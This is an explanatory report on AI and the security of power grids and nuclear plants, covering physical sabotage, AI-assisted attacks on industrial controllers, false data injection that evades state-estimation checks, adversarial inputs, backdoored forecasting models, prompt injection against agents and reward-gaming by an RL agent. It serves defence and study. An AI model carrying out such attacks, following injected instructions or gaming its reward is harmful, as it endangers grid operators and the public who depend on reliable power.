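In Ukraine, recovery depended on crews who knew the substations and on breakers that people could close by hand. A utility that let AI run its network and then cut its field crews could not have recovered this way. In Poland, software coordinating a fleet of solar farms would have lost its readings and its ability to send commands at the same moment, and a person in the control room would have been just as unable to monitor or control the farms until somebody reached the sites.

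### Terrorism against power supplies

Terrorism usually means violence or serious sabotage meant to coerce a government or frighten the public for a political, religious or ideological cause. It can be carried out by any method, including a cyberattack. UK law, for example, covers serious disruption of an electronic system. Whether an attack counts as terrorism depends partly on its motive, and blackouts that look alike can have very different motives.

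On 3 December 2022, somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days. Two years later the police had arrested nobody and established no motive, though many people suspected extremists. On Christmas Day 2022, two men damaged four substations in Washington State and cut power to thousands of customers. They told investigators they wanted to burgle a business while the power was out.

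The ideological motive is much clearer in a plot to attack substations around Baltimore, which the FBI stopped in 2023. The two plotters, one of them the founder of a neo-Nazi group, hoped a long blackout would set off wider social collapse. US courts convicted both.

Someone set fire to high-voltage cables in Berlin on 3 January 2026, in freezing weather. About 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses lost power, some of them for four days. A left-wing extremist network known as the Volcano Group claimed responsibility in a letter condemning the fossil-fuel economy. Federal prosecutors took over the case and investigated it as suspected terrorism. The letter makes a political motive likely, though it is weaker evidence than a conviction. No political motive is known for the Moore County attack.

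Physical attacks like these can do more harm than the largest known cyberattack on a grid. That attack, in Ukraine in 2015, cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. If customers in Berlin were without power for an average of two days, the 45,000 households alone lost about 2.2 million customer-hours. Crews have to repair or replace equipment damaged by fire or bullets, while a breaker that a hacker opens is usually undamaged. Extremists who want a local blackout therefore have little need to hack the grid.

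States may also use people who look like terrorists. In October 2026, Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, warned of "state-sponsored terrorism" against everyday infrastructure by Russia or other hostile powers (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware 'highly likely' to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). A state could supply an extremist group with money and with hacking tools that the group could not have built itself, even with AI.

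### What an intruder could do to a reactor

The most famous digital attack on a nuclear site hit an enrichment plant, not a reactor. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. It used a form of false data injection, showing operators normal-looking readings while the machines failed.

The recorded effects at nuclear power stations are milder. In January 2003 an untargeted internet worm got into the network at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and disabled a display of important safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and operators had separate instruments. In 2019 the Indian operator NPCIL confirmed malware on an office computer at the Kudankulam plant but said plant systems were unaffected.

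How much damage an intruder can do depends on how far into the plant the intrusion reaches.

| What the intruder reaches | Plausible result | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Stolen plans and personal records | Office computers cannot operate the reactor |
| Operator displays | Confusion, perhaps a precautionary shutdown | Separate instruments and a manual trip |
| Ordinary controls, such as those for pumps | An unwanted trip, damaged machines, lost output | The protection system has its own measurements |
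| Protection system | A needless trip, or no trip when the reactor needs one | Isolation, duplicate channels, manual trip, physical barriers |

A cyberattack could release radioactive material only if several safeguards failed together. The intruder would need to create a dangerous condition, stop the protection system from responding and prevent operators from stepping in. The fuel would then have to overheat enough to breach its metal cladding, and the radioactive material would have to escape from both the cooling circuit and the containment building. Malicious code cannot break through the building's thick concrete, but it might open a valve on a pipe that passes through it.

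The Saudi case shows that digital safety systems are not immune to attack. Reactors with older analogue protection, or with a hard-wired trip beside the digital one, give an intruder less to reprogram. A reactor is still dangerous after it shuts down, because the fuel needs cooling. If an attack on the grid cuts off outside power, the plant has to rely on its diesel generators. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces occupy, lost all outside power ten times between 2022 and September 2025. Its six reactors were shut down for most of that time, which gave staff much longer to respond. War damage to power lines caused these losses, but a cyberattack that blacked out a region could also leave a plant without outside power.

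British planners expect an attack on a nuclear plant to cause disruption rather than a radiation release. The government's 2026 National Risk Register describes an attack that interrupts normal operation until investigators have shown that the systems important to nuclear safety and security are unaffected. The plant operator EDF pointed out to Pashby (2026), in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, that the register does not propose a safety risk and that the disruption is "not a direct result of the attack". The cost comes from the checks, because the owner loses sales while the reactor is off, even if the intruder never got past an office computer.

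The register's nuclear entry also warns that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them possible for more people. An insider may be able to do serious damage without that help. In August 2014, somebody at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor drained the oil that lubricates the main turbine. The turbine overheated, and the reactor shut down and stayed off for more than four months. Investigators treated it as sabotage but had still not identified the culprit years later. The reactor itself was unharmed, which fits the pattern of heavy financial damage without a nuclear accident.

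### What AI has added so far

The clearest official evidence of AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment comes from an August 2026 warning by the NSA and four other US agencies that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller (NSA, 2026). The scripts passed for legitimate monitoring tools, and energy was among the targeted sectors. The agencies did not name the attackers but judged that they were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies also said AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools.

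The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destruction, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. Sabin reports that the type of controller named in the warning also played a key role in the attacks on US water systems. Hackers changed water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. This does not show that AI-written code caused those effects.

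Attackers targeted more than 100 water systems in at least 12 states in July 2026, according to CISA. None suffered significant disruption, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* notes. An earlier wave of attacks by Iran-linked hackers caused downtime and financial loss "in a few cases", according to a CISA alert from April 2026 reported by Tom's Hardware.

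Many of these attacks needed no AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes intruders who, since at least March 2026, had connected to controllers left open to the internet and changed the data on operators' screens. They did not need to exploit any software flaw to connect. An AI adviser that read the same data would have been misled too. Experts told Sabin that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break in. It reduces the time and expertise they need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses. Mueller said attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

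The need for engineering knowledge has protected industrial sites as much as passwords have. Help Net Security compares two attacks on Israeli targets. One attacker understood refrigeration well enough to destroy the compressors at a food factory, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Another group wrote malware for water and desalination plants, but a coding error made it delete itself, and the part meant to change the treatment process was unfinished.

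AI might supply some of the missing knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to help break into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water utility in Monterrey. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Anthropic's model, Claude, identified a gateway to the utility's industrial network as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to break into it. The attempt failed because the passwords were good enough, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

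Help Net Security considers Claude's identification of the gateway more important than the failed break-in, because the attacker had not known it was there. That is a fair reading, but recognising a gateway is much easier than knowing which valve to close behind it. Textbooks, and therefore the models, contain general engineering knowledge, but usually not how a particular plant is wired or which alarms its staff ignore. An attacker still has to steal that information or learn it from inside, which takes time and gives defenders a chance to notice.

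### Tests and forecasts

In October 2026 Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Frenos sells security products to industrial companies, so it stands to gain if they worry about attacks. Sabin reports that the work included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to achieve a given objective.

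| Models | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| The three most successful | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three that Frenos placed at the frontier of capability | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Oddly, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, did better than three frontier models. Refusals to help with an attack could partly explain this, but outsiders cannot check because Frenos did not name the models. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said a better set-up around the models could have improved their results.

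A plan that succeeds in a test may fail at a real plant, where the attacker has to get in, reach the right controls and avoid detection, and the equipment has to behave as the plan assumed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, comes closer to testing this. It put seven models through two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a company network and one with seven steps on an industrial control system. Performance rose as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. On the industrial system, however, even the newest models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. The newest model tested dated from February 2026, and later models are considerably more capable.

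Better planning can still matter when an attacker tries many sites. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success at n sites is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting in and reaching the controls, and a good plan has a 10 per cent chance of working on the real equipment. If a model produces a good plan 30 per cent of the time, s is 0.3 per cent, and if it does so 90 per cent of the time, s is 0.9 per cent. An attack on a single plant will almost certainly fail with either model, but across 100 plants the better model raises the chance of at least one success from 26 to 60 per cent. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which they are not if the plants share a flaw or a good defence. AI can also raise n, since searching for exposed sites is easy to automate.

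AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The agency also thinks attackers will use AI more to extend known techniques than to find new flaws, AsiaOne reports.

Its best-known forecast is that it is "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will have been used in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use that phrase to mean a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. Milmo notes that the UK's definition of critical infrastructure includes food, health and finance as well as energy. A ransomware attack on a hospital's office computers could therefore fulfil the forecast without affecting the grid. In his lecture, Horne separately forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws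 in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. This forecast bears more directly on power companies, because such technology is common in substations and power plants.

### Could extremists mount a cyberattack?

Terrorist groups have so far lacked the skills to cause a blackout by hacking, and there is no publicly confirmed case of one doing so. Several official assessments suggest that AI could change this. In 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would enable a wider range of state and non-state attackers to break into systems. The US agencies' warning about AI-written scripts supports that view, because a small group can now get working code without an experienced programmer. If Frenos's result for the best open-weight model holds up, a group could also get planning help from a model on its own computer, where no AI company could notice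 and cut off its access.

However, experienced attackers with state backing failed to cause a blackout in Poland, and a chatbot is unlikely to give an extremist cell more capability than a state intelligence service already has. The Monterrey attacker had two advanced models but could not get past a reasonably strong password. Extremists also have an easier option. The attack in Berlin cut off power to tens of thousands of households and did not require any understanding of control systems.

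Hacking does offer such groups some advantages. They can do it from another country, with less risk of arrest, and try it against many places at once. A group that mainly wants attention may not need a large blackout. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure appeals to state hackers because even small disruptions can be highly visible, and the same would be true for terrorists. For now, AI is therefore more likely to help an extremist group disrupt a small, badly protected site than black out a region. A small water utility or generator whose controls are open to the internet is a more realistic target than a transmission grid or a reactor.

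## Tampering with data, training, instructions and supply chain

An attacker who can change the information that software uses to operate a breaker or valve does not need to reach the equipment itself. As operators delegate more decisions to AI, they rely on more of this information, including live measurements, weather feeds, training records, emails and the model itself. Saman Zonouz calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid", and Georgia Tech reports that Zonouz's laboratory has tricked AI systems with false data in several studies.

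| Route | What the attacker must be able to change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection | Meter readings on their way to the control centre | People and software see a grid state that does not exist |
| Adversarial input | Something a model reads, such as a weather feed | The model gives a wrong forecast, label or command |
| Data poisoning | Records used to train a model | The model learns a wrong pattern or a hidden trigger |
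| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | The model follows the attacker's instructions |
| Supply-chain compromise | A vendor's model, update or cloud service | Customers install or rely on the altered version |

### False readings that agree with one another

The state estimation that gives a control room its picture of the grid also exposes faulty meters. A simplified version treats every reading as a weighted sum of the unknown quantities:

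z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state of the grid and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers relating each reading to the state, based on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The software finds the best-fitting state, x̂, and compares the actual readings with those that x̂ would produce. It raises an alarm if the overall difference, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

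Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check has a blind spot. Suppose an attacker adds false amounts a to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimated state. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the difference becomes

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

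The false amounts cancel out. If the true readings would have passed the check, so will the false ones, however large the error.

For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure the flow on one power line. The true flow is 100 megawatts, and the best-fitting estimate is the average of the readings.

| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Differences (MW) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
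| 130, 100, 100 | 110 | 20, −10, −10 | Yes |
| 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 130, 130, 100 (third meter protected) | 120 | 10, 10, −20 | Yes |

A single false meter reading stands out because it disagrees with the others, so an attacker can avoid notice by altering three readings to agree. If the attacker can alter only two of the three, the readings disagree again, but the one from the unaltered meter fits worst. Software that discards the worst-fitting reading would then throw out the only true one, so engineers have to tell it which meter to trust.

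On a real grid the meters measure different things, and the attacker has to alter every reading that the false state would affect, though these may be few. On standard test grids with 9 to 300 nodes, Liu and colleagues found that four well-chosen meters were always enough to create some undetected error. An attacker who wanted a particular error in one part of the state needed at most 27 of the 1,122 meters on the largest grid. One who could reach only a random selection would need 30 to 70 per cent of them for a reasonable chance of success. These results assume that the attacker knows H completely, which Liu and colleagues concede is "in general not easy to access", and can change the readings before the software uses them.

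*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* showed that operators can detect this attack if and only if they protect a set of "basic" measurements, which come from just enough meters to determine the grid's whole state. That is one meter in the three-meter example and about 300 of the 1,122 meters on the 300-node grid. Protecting so many would be expensive, although it can mean locking cabinets and authenticating messages rather than buying new meters.

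### What learned detectors have changed

The 2009 proof used simplified equations, but the blind spot also exists in the fuller equations that control rooms use. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who knew a 14-node grid completely. The attacker shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees without triggering an alarm from the usual check.

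Machine learning does not help if the detector receives only the differences that the usual check uses, because the attack leaves them unchanged. In a simplified model of the same grid, a detector that used these differences and the network traffic caught 6 per cent of such attacks, which was also its false-alarm rate, so it did no better than guessing. It caught almost every attack in which someone changed readings without knowing the grid. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that did not quite fit together. On recordings of real control traffic, a detector that used only network traffic caught 98 per cent of the periods in which an attacker blocked reports, but only 11 per cent of those in which an attacker changed a value, because changing a value left the traffic looking much the same.

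Detectors do better when they examine the estimated state itself. Hoque and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on a 118-node grid, introducing the false data at different speeds. One predicts the next state and flags departures from the prediction. The other learns which combinations of voltages are normal and flags unfamiliar ones.

| Growth of the error per time step | Caught by the prediction test | Caught by the learned-pattern test |
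|---|---|---|
| 0.10 degrees | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 degrees | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 degrees | 14% | 48% |

The learned-pattern test also had fewer false alarms, at 1.1 per cent compared with 6.7 per cent. A slow attack still had about an even chance of escaping detection, but at the slowest speed it had caused an error of less than one degree by the time the 40-step simulation ended. The simulation used artificial demand, and real demand may follow less regular patterns.

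Attackers can also use machine learning, which reduces what they need to know about a grid. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on a simulated 300-node grid, using a year of real hourly demand from PJM. The attacker had past and present readings from the sensors it controlled, but no map of the grid and no knowledge of its detectors. The false readings evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84 per cent of the time on average, and the two usual consistency checks 83 and 86 per cent of the time. By the paper's own measure, they distorted the control centre's estimate of where demand was by 22 per cent. The averages cover attackers who controlled between a tenth and all of the sensors. On a large grid, even a tenth would be a great many to break into.

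Some AI-generated false readings can be detected because they contain too little noise. Real meters have small random errors, which a model trained to reproduce past readings tends to smooth away. The usual check raises an alarm only when readings fit the grid model too badly. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) adds an alarm for readings that fit too well. On 14-node and 118-node grids, with demand patterns from ERCOT, the two-sided check caught 89 to 99 per cent of the false data from three AI methods, while the usual check caught at most 5 per cent. About 4 per cent of normal readings caused false alarms. The tests assumed that the attacker had old readings but no model of the grid, and could replace everything the control centre received.

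In the same experiments, a neural network trained to detect attacks was almost perfect against the 2009 attack but scored zero against all three AI methods on both grids. The two-sided check caught only 70 per cent of attacks in one test where the errors of different meters were correlated, and the researchers did not try it on an attacker who puts the noise back. Islam and colleagues' attacker adds false amounts to genuine readings, which keep their noise, so the extra alarm might not catch that attack.

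Protecting sensors does not require predicting the next attack. It matters more as AI tools start from the estimated state of the grid. If that estimate is false, a simulation check such as the one in eGridGPT would test each plan against the wrong grid conditions.

### Small changes to a model's inputs

An adversarial input exploits the way a particular model responds to data. If f is a forecasting model, x its inputs and y the correct answer, the attacker looks for a change Δx that will

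maximise ‖f(x + Δx) − y‖ subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice.

Small changes can have a large effect because the attacker makes them all shift the result in the same direction. Suppose a demand forecast uses 24 hourly temperatures, and each extra degree in any hour adds 10 megawatts. Random errors of half a degree mostly cancel out, typically shifting the forecast by about 24 megawatts. If an attacker raises all 24 temperatures by half a degree, the forecast rises by 120 megawatts, although no single temperature looks wrong.

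An attacker may not need to enter the utility's network, because many inputs come from outside it. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers altered weather data from public sources. The false data distorts the demand forecast, which the utility uses to plan how to restore power after an outage. If the forecast is too low, the utility could reconnect more customers than it can supply and black them out again.

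The harm can also be modest. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that save money by using more electricity when they expect it to be cheap. They altered the inputs to a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices, assuming the attacker knew everything about the network. When the changes were small enough to be hard to spot, the factories kept about 90 per cent of the financial advantage of flexible operation. The harm depended on the direction of the changes as well as their size, because a factory buys at the wrong time if the forecast swaps cheap and expensive hours, but not if it is wrong by the same amount all day.

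Kortmann and Cramer review one study that found manipulated solar and wind forecasts could cause high economic losses and possibly an unstable grid. Another study they review found wind forecasts especially vulnerable when the wind was strong. A grid with many turbines also depends most on those forecasts in strong wind.

The same approach works on models that classify or control. A person may question an odd forecast, but a controller at level 3 or 4 acts on its inputs immediately. A battery controller given a false price may discharge in the afternoon and have nothing left for the evening peak. Security software is also vulnerable. When Hoque and colleagues let an attacker adjust false data in response to a detector's results, while keeping the data physically possible, the detector caught only 26 per cent of it.

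One defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include such attacks in the training data. This raised the share of attacks caught to 53 per cent, but the detector's overall score on ordinary data fell from 0.89 to 0.84 (1 is perfect). Studies of solar and wind forecasts have found the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so the owner has to accept slightly worse everyday performance in return for partial protection against a rare attack.

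Checking the inputs may be cheaper. A utility can compare its weather feed with a second supplier's and with its own thermometers, which then serve the same purpose as the protected meter. Averaging several models, as ERCOT does for its battery and large-load forecasts, offers little protection if they all use the same false weather data.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the records used to train a model. These records may sit on an office server, in a vendor's cloud or in a public dataset, where security is often weaker than in a control room. The effect can last long after the attacker loses access, because it remains until someone retrains the model on clean data.

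An attacker can corrupt a model that keeps learning from live data without breaking into the archive of training data. For example, a detector might raise an alarm when a bearing is more than 3 °C hotter than normal, and relearn the normal temperature each month. An attacker who raises the reported temperature by 2 °C a month never triggers the alarm. After six months the reading is 12 °C too high, and the detector treats it as normal. Keeping a fixed copy of trusted early data and testing every new version of the model against it would reveal the shift.

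A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker adds training examples that pair an unusual pattern with a wrong answer, and the trained model works normally until that pattern appears in its inputs. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in models that forecast the output of small energy sources, such as solar panels. Software uses these forecasts to run local distribution networks. The attacker could add training data and see the inputs and outputs of the forecasting and planning software, but knew nothing about the model's internal design. The triggered forecasts disrupted the network in tests on three operating tasks.

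Chen and colleagues also found that the size of the forecast error did not reliably predict the damage. An error of 5 megawatts may be harmless at midnight but overload a line in the early evening, when the line is already near its limit. A utility that judges a model by its average error could therefore miss both the trigger and its consequences. Testing the model on a full year of past data would not reveal the trigger if it never occurs in that year.

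The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the live inputs where the trigger has to appear. Defenders can interrupt the first by recording where every batch of training data came from and who changed it, and the second by checking live inputs against independent sensors. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep training data within their organisation's control and to find out how vendors use it. They also warn that poisoning can be accidental, as when engineers retrain a monitoring model on readings from a worn bearing.

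### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. Prompt injection exploits this. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes it as essentially blurring the boundary between data and instructions. For example, an operator may ask an assistant to summarise 40 outage reports, one of which contains an instruction to call a certain outage minor. The model may follow that instruction, even though a person would find it strange.

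This attack requires very little access. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who cannot alter the model, its standing instructions or its tools, and can only influence the text it processes. That text could arrive in an email, a supplier's manual or a maintenance request. Even a computer log can contain text from outsiders, such as the username entered in a failed login. The attacker can make a summary misleading without knowing any power engineering, though that knowledge would help them choose what the summary should contain.

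The possible harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot can only mislead its reader, but an agent, meaning a language model that can use other software, can also act. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that a hidden instruction can affect which tool an agent picks, the values it enters and how it interprets the results. An agent that sorts security alerts might close a real one. If it can also change access rules, it might let the intruder in.

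These works cover agents in general, not grids or nuclear plants, and do not measure how often an attack on a utility would succeed. However, the same weakness could easily affect utilities, because they want language models to read large amounts of text from many sources.

Telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions is a weak defence, since the model has to judge what is suspicious from the same text. Limiting the agent's powers is safer. An agent that reads emails from outside the company should not be able to change settings or approve work. If it proposes a change, a person should read the original report before deciding whether to approve it, because a summary may already contain the attacker's version. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend inspecting both prompts and outputs, and giving each AI system its own identity in the logs. Investigators can then tell whether a person or an agent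 made a change.

### Vendors, cloud services and updates

Few utilities build their AI from scratch. Stewart and colleagues describe utilities buying finished models, tools with models inside, and devices such as smart meters that contain AI. A utility that develops its own model often starts with one that another company trained and adapts the last part to its own task. A hidden trigger in the original model may survive this adaptation.

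Buying AI software from a familiar organisation changes the supply chain risk but does not remove it. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity supplier, developed a private AI platform called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Its promoters say it avoids the security risks of open public models, but cooperatives that use it depend on how well Dairyland protects the software.

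An intruder who gets into a vendor's systems can alter a model or an update and wait for customers to install it, without breaking into any utility or knowing how its grid is wired. A cloud service needs no installation, so an altered model could start giving wrong answers to every customer the same day. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that some industrial devices with built-in AI may not work without an internet connection.

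The agencies want contracts to require vendors to supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to say where its AI models run. Vendors should also have to tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and customers should be able to switch AI features off. The agencies also want buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without the vendor's cloud. When data does leave the plant, they prefer designs that send it out without giving the AI a standing connection back in. The advice is sensible, but the guidance offers no incidents or measurements to show how much each step helps, and a small cooperative may struggle to get such terms.

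A bill of materials can show which AI model a product contains but not what the model has learned. Engineers can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line, but a model consists of thousands or billions of numbers, and comparing them shows that something has changed without showing what the change will do. A utility can run the new version beside the old one on recorded data before relying on it, and keep the old one ready as a fallback. The comparison would expose a clumsy change but not a well-hidden trigger.

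Equipment makers use digital signatures to stop others from tampering with updates. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key before installing it. A valid signature proves that the file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since it was signed, but it does not protect against an intruder who altered the file before then. Some control systems authenticate commands in a similar way, while many older ones accept commands without checking them.

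Signatures also depend on mathematical operations that attackers cannot reverse. If researchers find a weakness in a signature algorithm, attackers may eventually learn to forge its signatures, and a device that still trusted them would accept a malicious update or command as genuine.

This danger is greater for a substation than for a phone, because control devices stay in service much longer and some may have a permanently built-in method of checking signatures. If the maker can replace this method, the replacement arrives as a signed update, so owners need to install it while the old signatures can still be trusted. Utilities can start by listing which devices check signatures, which algorithm each one uses and which devices cannot change it.

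### One model at many sites

When many sites use the same AI model, they share a risk that is not visible at any single site. Suppose 50 battery sites of 40 megawatts each use AI controllers, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that an attacker finds and uses a flaw in any given controller's model. On average, one site a year is affected, whether the sites use 50 unrelated models or all use the same one. With unrelated models, the failures are scattered and the grid can absorb them, but with a shared model all 50 sites fail together, once in 50 years on average. If they were all supplying power, the grid would lose 2,000 megawatts, which an operator with enough reserve for a loss of 1,800 megawatts could not cover.

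The N-1 rule does not cover a problem in software that several sites share, because it plans for the loss of a single component. The sites may be hundreds of miles apart and belong to different companies, so no operator would think of them as one component. To include shared software in their planning, operators first need to know which sites use it, and many owners may not know which model is inside a product they bought.

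A widely sold product may also be a better target, because an attacker who buys or steals one copy can test attacks on it in private and then use them on every other customer. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, attacks worked better with access to the real detector, which normally scored 0.96 out of 1. Changes designed on a substitute model lowered its score to 0.80, no further than random changes did, while an attacker who could query the detector itself lowered it to 0.67. The changes did not have to be physically possible, so these figures describe a worst case.

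Using models from different vendors reduces the danger, but less than it might seem, because two vendors may have adapted the same original model, trained on the same public data or rented the same cloud. Earlier machine learning research also found that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another. A simple rule-based check beside the AI adds more variety than a second neural network trained in the same way. Installing updates at a few sites first also helps, because an obvious fault would appear before the update reached all 50.

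### Why insiders matter

Insiders already have much of the knowledge and access these attacks require. An engineer may know the grid's layout, have permission to change meter settings and be able to edit the data that trains a forecasting model. An outsider has to steal or infer the missing knowledge. In the experiments, the usual check failed to detect false data only when the attacker's knowledge was nearly complete, and half-informed attackers were the easiest to catch. Islam and colleagues note that the strongest attacker in some earlier studies is an insider who knows the full layout of the network.

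A vendor's employee can be an insider at dozens of utilities without being on any of their staff lists. Stolen documents can also give an outsider an insider's knowledge. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore ask owners to protect network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of control logic, which stay useful to attackers for years. Sending such files to an outside AI service so that it can answer engineers' questions creates another copy that attackers could steal.

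Dividing the work makes it harder for one person to misuse their access. The person who prepares the training data should not also approve the finished model, and two people should sign off any change to a model that can operate equipment. Both should be able to see exactly which data and settings changed. It also helps if the engineers who can edit the AI's data cannot alter the protected meters that would expose a false reading.

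## Failures with no attacker

An AI system can give a wrong answer even when every reading is genuine and nobody has tampered with its software. The grid may have changed since engineers trained the model, or the engineers may have rewarded the wrong behaviour in training. From the control room, such a fault can look much like an attack, since either can freeze a screen or disconnect equipment for no obvious reason.

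### When the training data no longer fits

Drift can develop without anyone changing the model. Suppose a utility trains a model to forecast demand using ten years of records, and 200,000 homes then install 5-kilowatt solar panels. In the old records, a hot, sunny afternoon meant high demand on the grid because people ran their air conditioning. They still do, but the new panels now supply part of the power. If the panels run at 70 per cent of capacity, the forecast is 700 megawatts too high, and operators may start a power station they do not need.

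The forecast is still as accurate as before at night. If the error lasts four hours a day on half the days of the year, it averages only 58 megawatts over all hours, so a yearly accuracy figure might not reveal it.

Rare events are hard for a forecasting model to learn. A cold spell that comes once in 30 years has a 71 per cent chance of not appearing in ten years of records. Even if it does appear, it may have little effect on training, because a forecast that is 5,000 megawatts too low for ten hours adds only about 0.6 megawatts to the average error over the decade.

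Engineers can add simulated cold spells to the training data, but a simulator produces only the kinds of failure its designers built in. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. A simulator that tracked overloaded lines, but not the voltage at which solar farms disconnect, might never produce such a blackout.

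### Bad scores and invented answers

Training makes a reinforcement learning agent good at raising its score, whether or not the score reflects what operators want. For example, an agent might gain 1 point for every five-minute step in which it saves money by running a line close to its limit, and lose 1,000 points for a blackout. If running close to the limit adds 0.05 per cent to the chance of a blackout in each step, the expected penalty is

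0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 points

The gain is larger than the expected penalty, so the agent learns to take the risk. After 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, the chance of a blackout has reached 39 per cent. A penalty of 10,000 points would remove the incentive, but engineers can calculate that figure only if they know how much risk each step adds, and they have little data on this because blackouts are rare. If they choose an enormous penalty instead, the agent may keep expensive generators running all day to avoid a negligible risk.

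Language models can also make up plausible information when data is missing. An assistant that has lost its live data might report that a line is in service, because most lines are. A person made a similar mistake on the afternoon of the 2003 North American blackout, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. An engineer at MISO, which oversaw grid reliability in the region, was trying to get its state estimation software to work and suspected that one line was out. An operator wrongly said it was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to match the readings to a grid that included the line, until a call to a neighbouring grid operator confirmed that it was out.

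### August 2003: the alarms stop

The alarm program that failed at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the 2003 blackout began, was conventional software, not AI. It stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. Operators still received readings and could send commands, but they got no more alarms and did not know the program had stopped.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimation stops giving reliable results |
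| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees and disconnect, at 88% and 93% |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |
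| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects and the blackout spreads out of control |

The backup failed because it took over the program while it was still stalled. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and some chart pens kept drawing a straight line at the last valid reading. The servers had automatically paged the IT staff. After the restart, diagnostics showed the expected programs running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not check with the control room.

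Operators had other clues. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the call because it did not match what FirstEnergy's own system showed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, just before 15:05 the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 failures that investigators later simulated. Once the first line disconnected, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

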